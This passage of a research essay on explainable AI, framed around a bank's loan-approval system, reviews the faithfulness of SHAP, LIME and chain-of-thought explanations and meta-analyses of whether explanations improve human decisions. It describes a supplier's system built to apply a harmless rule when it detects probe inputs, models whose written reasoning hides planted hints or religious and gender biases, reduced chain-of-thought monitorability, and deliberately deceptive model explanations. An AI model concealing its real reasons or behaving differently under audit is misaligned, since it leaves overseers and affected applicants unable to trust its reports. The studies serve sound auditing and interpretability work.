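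Barez and colleagues divide this into four conditions. *Causal relevance* means that each stated reason makes a difference. If the estimate would be the same for someone with a steady job, the new job was not a reason. *Causal dependence* means that the conclusion follows from the stated reasons and not from something else, such as the applicant's postcode. *Completeness* means that the explanation leaves out nothing critical. *Soundness* means that the reasoning meets the proper standards, such as those of logic or law. This last condition fits less well, because a system can reason badly and still have an explanation that describes its bad reasoning correctly. They accept this and say soundness is not a strict requirement.

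Post-hoc methods often give different explanations of the same recommendation. The bank's system raises its estimate once debts pass €20,000, but further debt has no effect. Methods that use gradients, which measure how much the output changes when an input changes very slightly, would give this applicant's debts a score of zero, since owing €50,001 is no worse than owing €50,000. SHAP gives debts the largest share. LIME could give debts a score of zero if its invented applicants owe between €45,000 and €55,000, or the largest share if they owe between nothing and €100,000. Each method correctly measures something slightly different, but the officer sees only the score.

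Günther and colleagues cite several studies in which common methods gave widely different results, or results that changed with such settings. According to *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026), two almost identical inputs can also get very different explanations even when the prediction is the same.

Other explanations stay the same when they should change. Afroogh and colleagues describe an experiment by Julius Adebayo and others, who replaced the learned numbers inside an image model with random ones. Some heat-map methods, particularly Guided Backpropagation, still produced much the same picture, so that picture cannot have shown what the model had learned. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin gives a related example, in which a method produced almost identical heat maps of a photograph of a dog to explain the labels "husky" and "flute".

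An explanation can also hide a system's bias. Around 2019, Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani showed this with a system for bail decisions that used race and gender. They wrote explanations that closely matched the system's outputs but replaced race and gender with features correlated with them. People with legal training were much more willing to trust the system after seeing these explanations.

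Soon afterwards, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how a dishonest supplier could make LIME and SHAP produce misleading explanations. Both methods work by running the system on invented applicants, who often look unlike real ones. The supplier can therefore build a system that applies a harmless rule to applicants it detects as invented and a biased rule to everyone else. The explanation then describes the harmless rule. The supplier doesn't have to tamper with LIME or SHAP, so an officer who checked that the bank was using the standard software would find nothing wrong.

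### The case for models that people can read

In 2019, Rudin called for an end to post-hoc explanations in high-stakes decisions and for the use of readable models instead. Her main argument is that a simplified account of a complicated model must differ from it somewhere, because otherwise the bank could use the simple account as its model and discard the complicated one. Someone looking at a single case therefore can't know whether the account is wrong in that case. Rudin also disputed that readable models are necessarily less accurate, especially for data in tables of meaningful features, such as loan data.

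Afroogh and colleagues mention a case in which an explanation suggested that a criminal-justice model depended on a person's race, when it more likely depended on age, which was correlated with race in that data.

Supporters of post-hoc methods reply that these methods work with any model, so nobody has to give up accuracy to get an explanation. How much this matters depends on the task. If a scorecard predicts defaults as well as a neural network does, using the scorecard loses no accuracy. But a short list of rules is unlikely to recognise tumours in scans as well as a neural network does.

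Readable models also become unreadable as they grow. The bank's system fits into a table of four rows, but a table for twenty yes/no features would need 1,048,576 rows. A scorecard avoids this by giving each feature a fixed number of points, which works only if features have few joint effects. In the first system above, adding the separate effects of debts and a new job to the starting 0.30 would give 0.60 instead of the true 0.80.

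Another reply is that an explanation can be useful without matching the model everywhere. Physicists ignore friction when it makes little difference, and the philosopher Will Fleisher has argued that explanations of AI can simplify similarly. Barez and colleagues use his argument to explain why a faithful explanation can leave out minor steps. The argument weakens Rudin's point, because a difference between the explanation and the model may not affect the decision. But someone still has to show that the omitted parts are minor.

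Günther and colleagues make part of this dispute precise. They consider all the systems that a user thinks possible and ask which of them an explanation rules out. They call the explanation *informative* if it narrows down how the system might treat other cases. They prove that common explanations are not informative if the system can be arbitrarily complex. This is true of SHAP and anchors, for example, when the system can be a decision tree (a sequence of yes/no questions) of any length. After seeing the explanation, the officer still can't exclude any pattern of decisions on a random sample of other applicants. No finite number of further explanations would help.

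The same methods become informative if the user knows that the system is simple enough, for instance that the tree has only a few levels. For counterfactuals, it is enough to know that the output cannot change too quickly as the inputs change. This supports Rudin's position, since explanations are most dependable for simple models, which are the easiest to understand without them. But suppliers of more complicated systems could guarantee a limit on how abruptly the output can change, and state that guarantee with the explanation.

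### What written reasoning leaves out

A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, may seem to avoid these problems because it comes before the answer and is in ordinary language. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. It classified 21.7% of all the papers, and 40% of the 35 medical papers, as relying on the written reasoning as a true account of how the model worked.

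Barez and colleagues also collect cases in which a model's account of its reasoning was not true. In one, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Part of the computation was a memorised shortcut for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, and did not mention the shortcut.

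Most tests of whether a model's explanation shows how it reached its answer use a planted hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 reasoning models, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believed it was correct. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. In 69.7% of these, a second language model judged that the written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

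How often models acknowledged a hint depended heavily on the type of hint. They acknowledged hints that seemed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key in 79.4% of cases, the professor's opinion in 53.9%, and the claim that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation in 35.5%. These figures depend partly on how the cases were judged. A different way of classifying the same cases gave an overall rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7%.

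Which part of the output the user sees may matter more. Reasoning models write their working separately from their final answer, and many products show only the answer or a summary of the working. Using a cruder keyword search, Young found that the working mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases and the final answer in 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero, so a loan officer who read only its answers would never have learned about the hints.

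Planted hints are artificial, but *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) found similar omissions in reasoning about loan decisions. The researchers gave seven language models 2,500 synthetic loan applications in pairs that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's gender or religion. They looked for factors that changed decisions but were cited in the reasoning for at most 30% of the pairs with different outcomes.

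One of the models, Claude Sonnet 4, approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from majority religions. Where the decision changed, its reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair of applications with the same debt-to-income ratio, the reasoning treated the ratio as a decisive problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Five of the seven models also favoured women, usually without mentioning this in their reasoning.

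The effects are small, and the variations, which another language model wrote, may sometimes have changed more than the intended detail. To test the method, Arcuschin and colleagues gave a model secret biases. The method found 85% of them and did not wrongly flag any biases that the model stated openly.

Models can also contradict themselves without any hint or bias. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites research in which models argued for "yes" both when asked whether X was greater than Y and when asked whether Y was greater than X, so at least one of the arguments must have been wrong.

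#### Is an omission unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful, since a short text cannot contain everything that affected an answer. In their experiments with small models, the hint test classed at least 80% of the reasoning as unfaithful. They then replaced some of that reasoning with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the text had affected some answers even though it did not mention the hint.

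They also had the models write many versions of their reasoning. With the professor hint, one model's chance of mentioning the hint at least once rose to almost 90% after 16 attempts. With a hint hidden in the question's formatting, more attempts made little difference.

This disagreement is partly about words, since Barez and colleagues count completeness as a condition of faithfulness. But the loan officer gets one explanation, not sixteen, and if it omits the decisive factor, it doesn't show how the system reached its recommendation, whether or not it counts as unfaithful.

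The strongest evidence in favour of models' explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. For example, if a model changes its diagnosis when a heart patient's age changes, a good explanation of the first diagnosis should have mentioned age. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases and had other language models make the predictions, with and without the explanation. Their measure is

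gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If observers predicted 70% of answers correctly without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain would be 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30%. The models' actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also improved predictions more than other models' explanations of the same answers, even when the other models were stronger, which suggests that models have some information about their own workings that outsiders lack. But between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five observers. One was GPT-5.2's explanation that it would let a car hit four men because it preferred not to intervene. When the experimenters swapped the men with the four women in the other lane, it intervened.

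These results are compatible with those of Arcuschin and colleagues. An explanation that correctly cites debts and income will help predict most loan decisions, even if it omits a small preference for one religion. Performance on predictive tests depends mostly on identifying the main factors, so a model can score well even if its explanations omit a bias that affects a few applicants in every hundred.

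*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research suggesting that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the task is too hard to do without it. It also cites evidence that models keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A language model can probably decide on a loan without writing anything down, so the reasoning it gives a loan officer may be less likely to be faithful. Newer models may need written reasoning less often. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in how well it could monitor GPT-6 Astra through its written reasoning.

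### A reader can judge only one of the two

A loan officer can judge whether an explanation is plausible, but not whether it is faithful. Either of the two accounts that Claude Sonnet 4 gave of the same debt ratio would satisfy a careful reader. The problem appears only when someone compares them, and the officer has just one applicant and one account. Even an experienced officer, who knows whether large debts are a good reason to refuse a loan, can't tell whether they were the system's reason.

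Relying on plausibility can even make matters worse. Suppose the system raised its estimate because the applicant typed their name without capital letters. A faithful explanation would give that reason, which would sound absurd and so alert the officer to a problem with the estimate. An unfaithful explanation that cited the applicant's debts would sound much more plausible. A supplier that chooses explanations by asking users which they find more convincing will tend to choose the one about debts.

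Afroogh and colleagues describe a related dilemma. Most users cannot understand a full and accurate technical account of a complex model, but an account they can understand leaves out or distorts what the model does. This is less of a problem for simpler systems. The four-row table of the bank's system, for example, is complete and easy to read. For a complex system, the officer has to depend on someone who can run it on many paired applications and compare the results. Arcuschin and colleagues did this without looking inside the models, so an outside auditor with permission to query the system could do the same.

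### Does explainable AI rest on false assumptions?

Afroogh and colleagues, a group of nearly fifty researchers, conclude that the attempt to explain black boxes to their users cannot be repaired. They attribute five false assumptions to the field:

- people need technical explanations in order to trust a system, or at least benefit from them;
- AI systems reason in much the same way as people;
- knowledge comes largely from computing over data;
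- AI can produce reliable knowledge without continual checking by experts;
- explanations lead users to the right amount of trust.

The assumptions about trust are claims about users, so experiments can test them. Haag's meta-analysis, for instance, found that adding explanations to AI advice improved people's decisions only slightly. The assumption that AI reasons like a person is a danger when a language model writes the explanation, because readers can easily imagine a human train of thought behind the prose. SHAP does not need that assumption, because the Shapley formula works the same way whatever happens inside the system. Explaining a refused loan does not seem to require either of the assumptions about knowledge. A loan officer can ask which inputs raised an estimate and still believe that experts should check everything the system produces.

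Afroogh and colleagues also make a logical argument, similar to Rudin's. Post-hoc methods explain one model with a second, simpler one. If the second model is completely faithful to the first, the first is no longer a black box and needs no explanation. If it is not, a third model is needed to explain how the first two are related, a fourth to explain the third, and so on indefinitely.

Neither half of this argument is convincing. An explanation can be accurate for one applicant and those like them without being able to replace the system for everyone else. And an imperfect explanation needs a test of how far it can be relied on, such as the one Mayne and colleagues devised, rather than another model to explain it. The argument also relies partly on a definition under which XAI could never succeed. Afroogh and colleagues define XAI so that its explanations are always either unfaithful or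 of unknown faithfulness, and they classify any model with a completely faithful explanation as "interpretable" instead.

Afroogh and colleagues make a stronger case with their practical objection that suppliers rarely report how faithful their explanations are. The failures described above show that faithfulness can't be assumed. The researchers would rather have experts verify and certify how well systems perform. They compare this to the use of acetaminophen (paracetamol), a painkiller that doctors have used safely for decades without fully understanding how it works.

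But the officer can't tell from a good overall record whether the system is right about this applicant, which is what an explanation is supposed to help with. Lending records are also less complete than those of a drug trial, which follows the patients who did not get the drug as well as those who did. A bank does not find out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can't tell how many of its refusals were mistakes.

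## Do explanations improve decisions, or only raise trust?

The loan officer wants an explanation that shows whether the system is right about this applicant. Researchers test whether explanations can do this by giving some people a recommendation alone and others the same recommendation with an explanation, then comparing their decisions. Separately, researchers have studied whether people trust a system more when they get explanations. On average, explanations are associated with somewhat more trust but hardly improve decisions.

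### Explanations and trust

In their meta-analysis *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) averaged the results of 90 studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The average correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196, so differences in explainability accounted for about 4% of the differences in trust.

The results varied widely, and chance explains only about a fifth of the variation. The true correlation could be close to zero in some settings and nearly 0.4 in others, judging by the spread that Atf and Lewis report.

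In their meta-analysis, Atf and Lewis report the correlation as 0.196 in one place and 0.194 in another. They call it both "weak" and "moderate", although anything below 0.3 is weak on their own scale. Thirty of the 90 studies measured trust through interviews or observation, and they do not explain how they got correlations from these.

They also don't separate experiments that added an explanation from surveys that asked users how understandable a system seemed. The difference matters because someone who likes a system may call it both understandable and trustworthy. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that gave explanations to 102 people but not to another 98, and also asked how transparent the system seemed. People's belief that the system was competent had a correlation of 0.77 with how transparent they thought it was, but only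 0.10 with whether they had received explanations.

The average also counts added trust in a bad system in the same way as added trust in a good one.

### Explanations and accuracy

Haag combined 33 experiments from 27 articles, all with tasks in which each answer was either right or wrong. The tasks ranged from judging the tone of beer reviews to guessing whether a meal was high in fat. A gain of five percentage points might be large in one task and small in another, so Haag used the *standardised mean difference*:

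standardised difference = (average score with explanations − average score without) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2021) tested 300 people, whose scores had a standard deviation of 10.9 percentage points, so a standardised difference of 0.5 in that experiment would mean a gain of about 5.5 points. The last column of the table converts Haag's results in the same way.

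| Comparison | Standardised difference | 95% confidence interval | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 5.7 |
| AI with explanations against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 1.0 |
| – experiments at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 | 0.5 |
| – experiments with some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 | 1.2 |
| – experiments at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 | 3.1 |

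People who received AI advice with explanations made clearly better decisions than people who had no help, but most of the benefit seems to come from the advice. People who saw both made about one more correct decision in every hundred than people who saw only the advice.

The real gain may be smaller still, because the experiments at higher risk of bias reported larger gains. Haag rated the experiments for this risk, looking for flaws such as unclear random assignment or excluding participants afterwards. In the low-risk experiments, the difference was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Leaving out only the four high-risk studies lowers the overall figure from 0.09 to 0.07, which is no longer statistically significant.

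The type of explanation made no significant difference. Feature attribution had an effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07, and counterfactuals and anchors together −0.02. Only feature attribution's effect was significantly above zero, but this does not show that it works best, because the other estimates are so imprecise that their true effects could also be 0.11.

The correlation of 0.196 with trust would correspond roughly to a standardised difference of 0.40 if all 90 trust studies had compared two equal groups, one with explanations and one without. That is more than four times the difference of 0.09 for accuracy. However, surveys in which people rated both trust and explainability may have inflated the trust figure.

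Haag's results are close to those of the first meta-analysis on the subject, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022). It covered only nine articles and found a difference of 0.59 between people who had AI with explanations and people who had no help. The difference between AI with and without explanations was 0.07, which was not significant. The meta-analysis also estimated that the true effect of adding explanations in a new study could be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74, so an average near zero can include explanations that help a lot and others that do substantial harm.

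The earlier meta-analysis counted a confidence score, the system's stated probability of being right, as an explanation, whereas Haag counted advice with a confidence score as advice without an explanation. Some experiments in Haag's analysis therefore tested whether explanations add anything to a confidence score, which is a harder test than whether they add anything to advice alone.

### How accuracy can rise without better judgement

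In the example of the hundred cases, Explanation A raised accuracy just by making the officer follow the system more often. Accuracy is therefore only a partial measure of calibration. Suppose the system is right in a share p of yes/no cases. If an explanation makes people follow right recommendations r percentage points more often and wrong ones w points more often, then

change in accuracy = p × r − (1 − p) × w

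By this formula, Haag's one-point gain could come from people following an 80%-accurate system just 1.7 points more often, whether or not it was right. It could also come from much larger changes that nearly cancel out, such as people following right recommendations 5 points more often and wrong ones 15 points more often. Haag acknowledges that accuracy does not capture calibration, decision time, confidence or long-term learning.

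### Experiments with evenly matched people and systems

Several early experiments found that explanations improved decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed eight experiments on explanations and found that in all of them the system did better alone than people did with its help. In one, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy alone and 75% with help, but the system alone was 87% accurate. Anything that made participants follow the system more often, even blindly, would probably have raised their scores.

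One of the eight was an experiment on house prices by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others, who published the final version in 2021. They varied how many facts the model used and whether people could see how it combined them. People were better at predicting the output of a model that used few facts and showed how it combined them, but they did not follow it more closely when doing so would have helped. Seeing how a model worked also made people worse at correcting its large mistakes, possibly because they had too much information to take in.

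Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, chose a task in which people were not far behind the system. People working alone were right about 65% of the time and the system 75%. Participants used details such as age, education and occupation to guess whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They then saw the system's prediction and chose whether to keep their own guess or use the system's.

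In the first experiment, with 72 people, some participants also saw how confident the system was. They switched to its answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, whereas those who did not see its confidence switched about equally often at every confidence level. Confidence scores therefore helped people judge when to trust the system, but did not make their decisions more accurate. The cases that were hard for the system were also hard for people, so they could not do better than the system when its confidence was low.

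In the second experiment, participants saw a bar chart of Shapley values instead of a confidence score. They switched about as often as people who saw only the prediction, whether the system's confidence was high or low. But only nine people saw the charts, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Bansal and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 1,626 people and three tasks. In two tasks, people judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive. In the third, they answered questions from the American law-school admission test. The researchers chose cases on which people and the system were about equally accurate. For the reviews, they also paid a bonus that nobody could earn just by copying the system. Everyone with AI help saw a confidence score, and some also got explanations, which were highlights of influential words or phrases for the reviews and short written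 arguments for the law-school questions.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the system was right 84% of the time. People who saw the system's answer and confidence score were right 89% of the time, better than either alone. Adding an explanation did not change accuracy significantly (88%). On the beer reviews and the law-school questions, explanations raised people's accuracy when the system was right and lowered it when the system was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

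In the book review task, by contrast, people with explanations were right about 5% more often than those with only the confidence score when the system was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the system's mistakes in this task were obvious to people, who may have learned to rely on it less.

People's opinions of the AI's help were a poor guide to their results. Among those who judged beer reviews with highlights chosen by a person, 70% said the AI had helped, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score. On the law-school questions, the figures were 63% and 45%. These explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in either task, though a company that tested them with a satisfaction survey would have concluded that they worked.

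Alufaisan and colleagues tested anchors, a different kind of explanation, with predictions of income and reoffending. The system's predictions improved people's guesses about income but not about reoffending, and adding explanations made no significant difference to either. People had some ability to tell when the system was wrong, but explanations did not improve that ability.

Newer experiments have found much the same. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, while their confidence rose. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations written by a language model led people to rely more on the AI, mostly when its predictions were wrong.

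### Trust, responsibility and wrong advice

Matschak and colleagues studied why explanations might lead people to follow wrong advice. Their 200 participants judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000, then saw the system's answer and could change their own. About half also saw SHAP explanations. The researchers altered some of the system's input so that it was right only half the time, and they never told participants how they were doing. The advice made participants' answers slightly less accurate overall, since each person changed a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times on average and a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times.

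Participants then rated the system's transparency, competence, and responsibility for the result. Those who rated it more transparent also rated it more competent and more responsible, and higher ratings of competence and of responsibility were both associated with following wrong advice more often. A person who thinks the system shares responsibility may feel less need to check its answer.

But once the researchers accounted for these two beliefs, people who found the system more transparent followed *less* wrong advice. This suggests that understanding the system may also help people resist its mistakes. The researchers' statistical model gives a strength for each of these links:

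0.21 (through competence) + 0.22 (through responsibility) − 0.26 (direct) = 0.17

The overall link between transparency and following right advice was also 0.17, so people who found the system transparent followed both right and wrong advice more. But for right advice, the researchers could not show that beliefs about competence or responsibility played any part.

Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can make people rely too much on AI, but their evidence for this is indirect. Following wrong advice was linked to feeling that the system was transparent, and explanations raised that feeling only modestly. Receiving explanations correlated at 0.11 with harmful changes of answer and 0.04 with helpful ones, and with 200 people neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. Participants also gave their ratings after making all twelve decisions, so some may have rated the system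 highly because they had already followed it.

### A readable algorithm at a fashion company

In most of these experiments, researchers added explanations to a black box. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) instead compares a black box with an algorithm that people could read, the alternative Rudin favours. The researchers studied employees of a fashion company who decided how many products to send to each store. Brown's MIT Sloan School of Management article, *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, identifies the company as Tapestry, the owner of Coach and Kate Spade.

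For half the decisions, employees got a recommendation from a simple, readable algorithm, a weighted average of the past three weeks' sales. For the other half, it came from an opaque machine-learning model that used sixteen weeks of data, including promotions and holidays. Employees accepted the opaque model's recommendations more often. Brown reports that when they overruled the simple algorithm, stores ran out of stock more often and revenue fell, even in situations where the two algorithms performed about equally well.

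Interviews suggested that employees overruled the readable algorithm because they thought they understood how it had produced a number. DeStefano and colleagues call this *overconfident troubleshooting*. For example, an employee might cut an order after noticing that a busy weekend had raised the average, even though the weekend was an early sign of growing demand. Employees had less basis for overruling the black box because they couldn't see how it produced its numbers.

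However, employees knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the black box, and DeStefano and colleagues think this made them more willing to accept its advice. The two models also used different data, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference was due to readability. Still, the result is a counterexample to the idea that people always follow a system more when they can see how it works.

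### Why do explanations help so little?

This may be because people treat an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, whether or not the reasons are good. If so, explanations should make people follow right and wrong advice more often by similar amounts, and an irrelevant explanation should have almost as much effect as a relevant one. People's decisions should become more accurate only when the system is usually right in the cases where they disagree with it.

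The results for beer reviews and law-school questions fit this account. So does *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, which found no sign that people got better at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones. But Zhang and colleagues found that people did not switch to the AI's prediction more often when explanations were added, and the employees at Tapestry followed the readable algorithm less than the opaque one. An AI's apparent competence may matter more to people who cannot find fault with its reasons than to those who think they can.

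The experiments may also be too artificial to show a benefit. Crowd workers guessing strangers' incomes have little at stake and may know nothing that the system doesn't. If so, explanations should help people who have their own knowledge to compare with the system's reasons. The income experiment partly supports this, since people there had little to add when the system was unsure. But in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, people given a confidence score did better than either the system or people alone, so they had something to contribute, and explanations still didn't help. Being able to read the algorithm also didn't help at the fashion company, which was a real workplace. Few experiments test people doing their own jobs, so explanations may still help in other workplaces.

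The explanations may also have been poor. If so, better ones should help people reject wrong advice without rejecting more correct advice. Bansal and colleagues tested this by replacing the system's highlighted words with phrases chosen by a person. For the law-school questions, they also used written arguments. They adapted a preparation book's explanations of the correct answers and wrote similar arguments for the wrong ones. Neither change significantly improved accuracy.

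But these explanations were better mainly in being more plausible. When the system chose a wrong answer to a law-school question, people saw a well-written argument for that answer. The argument did not describe how the system had reached that answer, so it could not reveal a flaw in the system's reasoning. The experiment suggests that making explanations more convincing is not enough, but it provides little evidence about explanations that are more faithful or that make an answer easier to check. Haag could not test whether more valid explanations worked better, because most of the experiments did not report how valid their explanations were.

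An experiment could help show whether people use the content of an explanation by giving some people the real explanation and others an explanation from a different case. If the two groups followed right advice at the same rate, and wrong advice at the same rate, the content would not matter. If the real explanation led people to reject more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice, they would be using its content. Running the same test with loan officers, on applications like those they normally handle, would show whether the results from crowd workers apply to them.

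## What changes when a language model writes the explanation?

A chart of SHAP scores takes some effort to read. A language model can give the loan officer a paragraph instead. If the chart shows "debts: +30 points, new job: +20 points", the model might write that the applicant has large debts and started work only three months ago, so their income is not yet secure enough for another loan.

People seem to prefer explanations written as prose. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, by Laura Marusich and colleagues, describes research in which David Martens and others had a language model turn SHAP scores and counterfactuals into short stories. General users found the stories more convincing than the originals in about nine cases out of ten. The SHAP stories also greatly improved people's understanding of the system's reasoning, but did not change how often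 they agreed with it.

Those stories were at least based on measurements of the system. A language model often writes its explanation from the case file alone, or makes the recommendation itself and then generates a justification for it.

### Why good prose is weak evidence

A SHAP score is calculated, so if the new job raised the system's estimate of default risk, the bar for "new job" points towards default however it is labelled. But a language model can use the same fact to justify either decision. It can explain a refusal by calling the new job a sign of insecure income, or an approval by saying that the applicant has just found work and is now better able to repay. Both explanations fit the application form, and an experienced banker might write either.

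A model can also change its tone without changing its answer. Marusich and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the same facts about a person three times, changing only whether the final instruction asked for a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The model made the same prediction all three times for 111 of 116 people, while its explanations became much more forceful. An officer therefore learns little from an explanation's forcefulness about how likely the prediction is to be right.

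The quality of a human adviser's argument is some evidence for its conclusion. A colleague who writes a clear, detailed case for refusing a loan has probably read the file, and would find it harder to write an equally good case for the wrong decision. A language model can write an equally good case for either decision in seconds.

Suppose a system is right 80% of the time, and its explanations convince the officer in 90% of the cases where it is right but only 45% of those where it is wrong. When an explanation convinces the officer, the chance that the system is right rises to

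(0.8 × 0.9) ÷ (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.45) = 0.89

If the explanations are convincing in 90% of cases whether the recommendation is right or wrong, the chance that it is right stays at 80% after the officer reads a convincing one, even though the officer feels surer.

Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment by Valdemar Danry and others in which deceptive explanations from a language model changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones. Those explanations were meant to deceive, whereas a model that recommends the wrong loan decision is usually just mistaken. But the experiment shows that a false explanation can be more convincing than a true one.

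### Screening proposals at MIT Solve

MIT Solve runs competitions for projects that address social problems, with up to $1 million in funding. In the first round, screeners check each proposal against a list of criteria and decide whether it should go further. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment in this round of a global health competition. The 228 screeners judged 48 real proposals and made 3,002 decisions, about thirteen each. Seventy-two counted as experts because they had ties to MIT Solve as employees, sponsors or reviewers, and the other 156 were non-experts.

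The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of three conditions. In one, screeners worked without AI. In another, they saw only GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the proposal. In the third, GPT-4 also gave a written rationale. Lane and colleagues stress that such a rationale is a plausible story to accompany the recommendation, not an account of how the model works.

Screeners with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on grounds that were a matter of judgement, people followed the recommendation 12 points more often if it came with a rationale, but a rationale made little difference when the grounds were factual. Experts and non-experts responded alike, although Zewe (2026) reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians were better than non-experts at catching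 an AI's mistakes about skin cancer.

#### How the findings changed

The 2024 results show how often people followed the advice, but not whether they should have. Later versions of the paper address this question, but their findings conflict.

The 2025 version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, reports that AI recommendations improved people's decisions with or without a rationale, and that the rationale brought no further improvement. The latest version, as quoted in Wright (2026), *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, instead finds that bare recommendations improve decisions but "narrative explanations do not, despite inducing higher compliance."

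All the versions describe the same experiment, so the difference presumably comes from the analysis. Both later versions support the conclusion that adding a rationale to the recommendation didn't help. Only the latest version includes the stronger claim that adding a rationale removed the recommendation's benefit, and that claim deserves more caution.

"Better" here means closer to the judgement of a panel of four human experts. Nobody yet knows which proposals would have improved anyone's health, and a panel, like a screener, can overlook an unusual idea. The 2025 version contains some evidence that rationales led people to reject more of the unconventional proposals with high potential.

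#### More rejections of good proposals

*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the latest version by the technology company Okoone, reports that screeners' decisions matched GPT-4's in roughly 75% of cases in both AI conditions. Screeners without AI never saw the recommendations but still matched them in 54% of cases, so much of the agreement in the other groups would have happened anyway.

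If agreement was about the same with and without a rationale, the rationale must mainly have affected *which* recommendations people followed. Wright reports that the rationale made people especially likely to follow recommendations to reject. They passed fewer proposals that the panel would have rejected, but rejected substantially more that the panel would have passed.

This can happen without any change in the agreement rate. As an invented example, suppose GPT-4 recommends passing 100 proposals and rejecting another 100, and the panel agrees with 80 of the recommendations in each group. Without rationales, screeners follow 75% of the recommendations in each group. With rationales, they follow 85% of the recommendations to reject and 65% of the recommendations to pass, whether or not the panel agrees.

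| | Bare recommendation | With rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with GPT-4 | 75% | 75% |
| Good proposals rejected | 35 | 45 |
| Weak proposals passed | 35 | 25 |
| Total mistakes | 70 | 70 |

Neither the agreement rate nor the number of mistakes would show that ten more good proposals had been rejected. For a competition looking for new ideas, rejecting a good proposal may be worse than advancing a weak one, because the next round would catch many of the weak proposals but nobody would look at the rejected ones again. A fraud investigator deciding which claims to examine might prefer the opposite balance.

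#### Reading instead of checking

According to Wright, the researchers think that people read the rationale instead of checking the proposal. They found fewer correct rejections of the AI's advice, which they call "productive overrides", when GPT-4 gave its reasons. The 2025 version adds that people were more likely to follow rationales that were persuasive and consistent across criteria. Such consistency is less reassuring when one model wrote all the judgements than it would be if a different person had judged each criterion.

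*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) offers more direct evidence of people reading instead of checking. The study tracked the eye movements of people deciding whether to accept AI advice about a hospital's shift plan. When the advice came with an explanation, people looked more at the explanation and less at the plan. But they did not accept more of the advice, so less checking does not always lead to more agreement.

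In the 2024 version of the MIT Solve study, which used mouse movements to measure engagement, screeners who engaged more deeply with a recommendation to reject on factual grounds were more likely to overrule it, particularly when it came with a rationale. When the grounds were a matter of judgement, those who engaged more deeply were more likely to agree, particularly when there was no rationale. Closer attention may have helped with factual claims because screeners could look them up. But the researchers did not control how closely screeners engaged, and some may have engaged more because they already disagreed and wanted evidence.

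### Does a more persuasive explanation do more harm?

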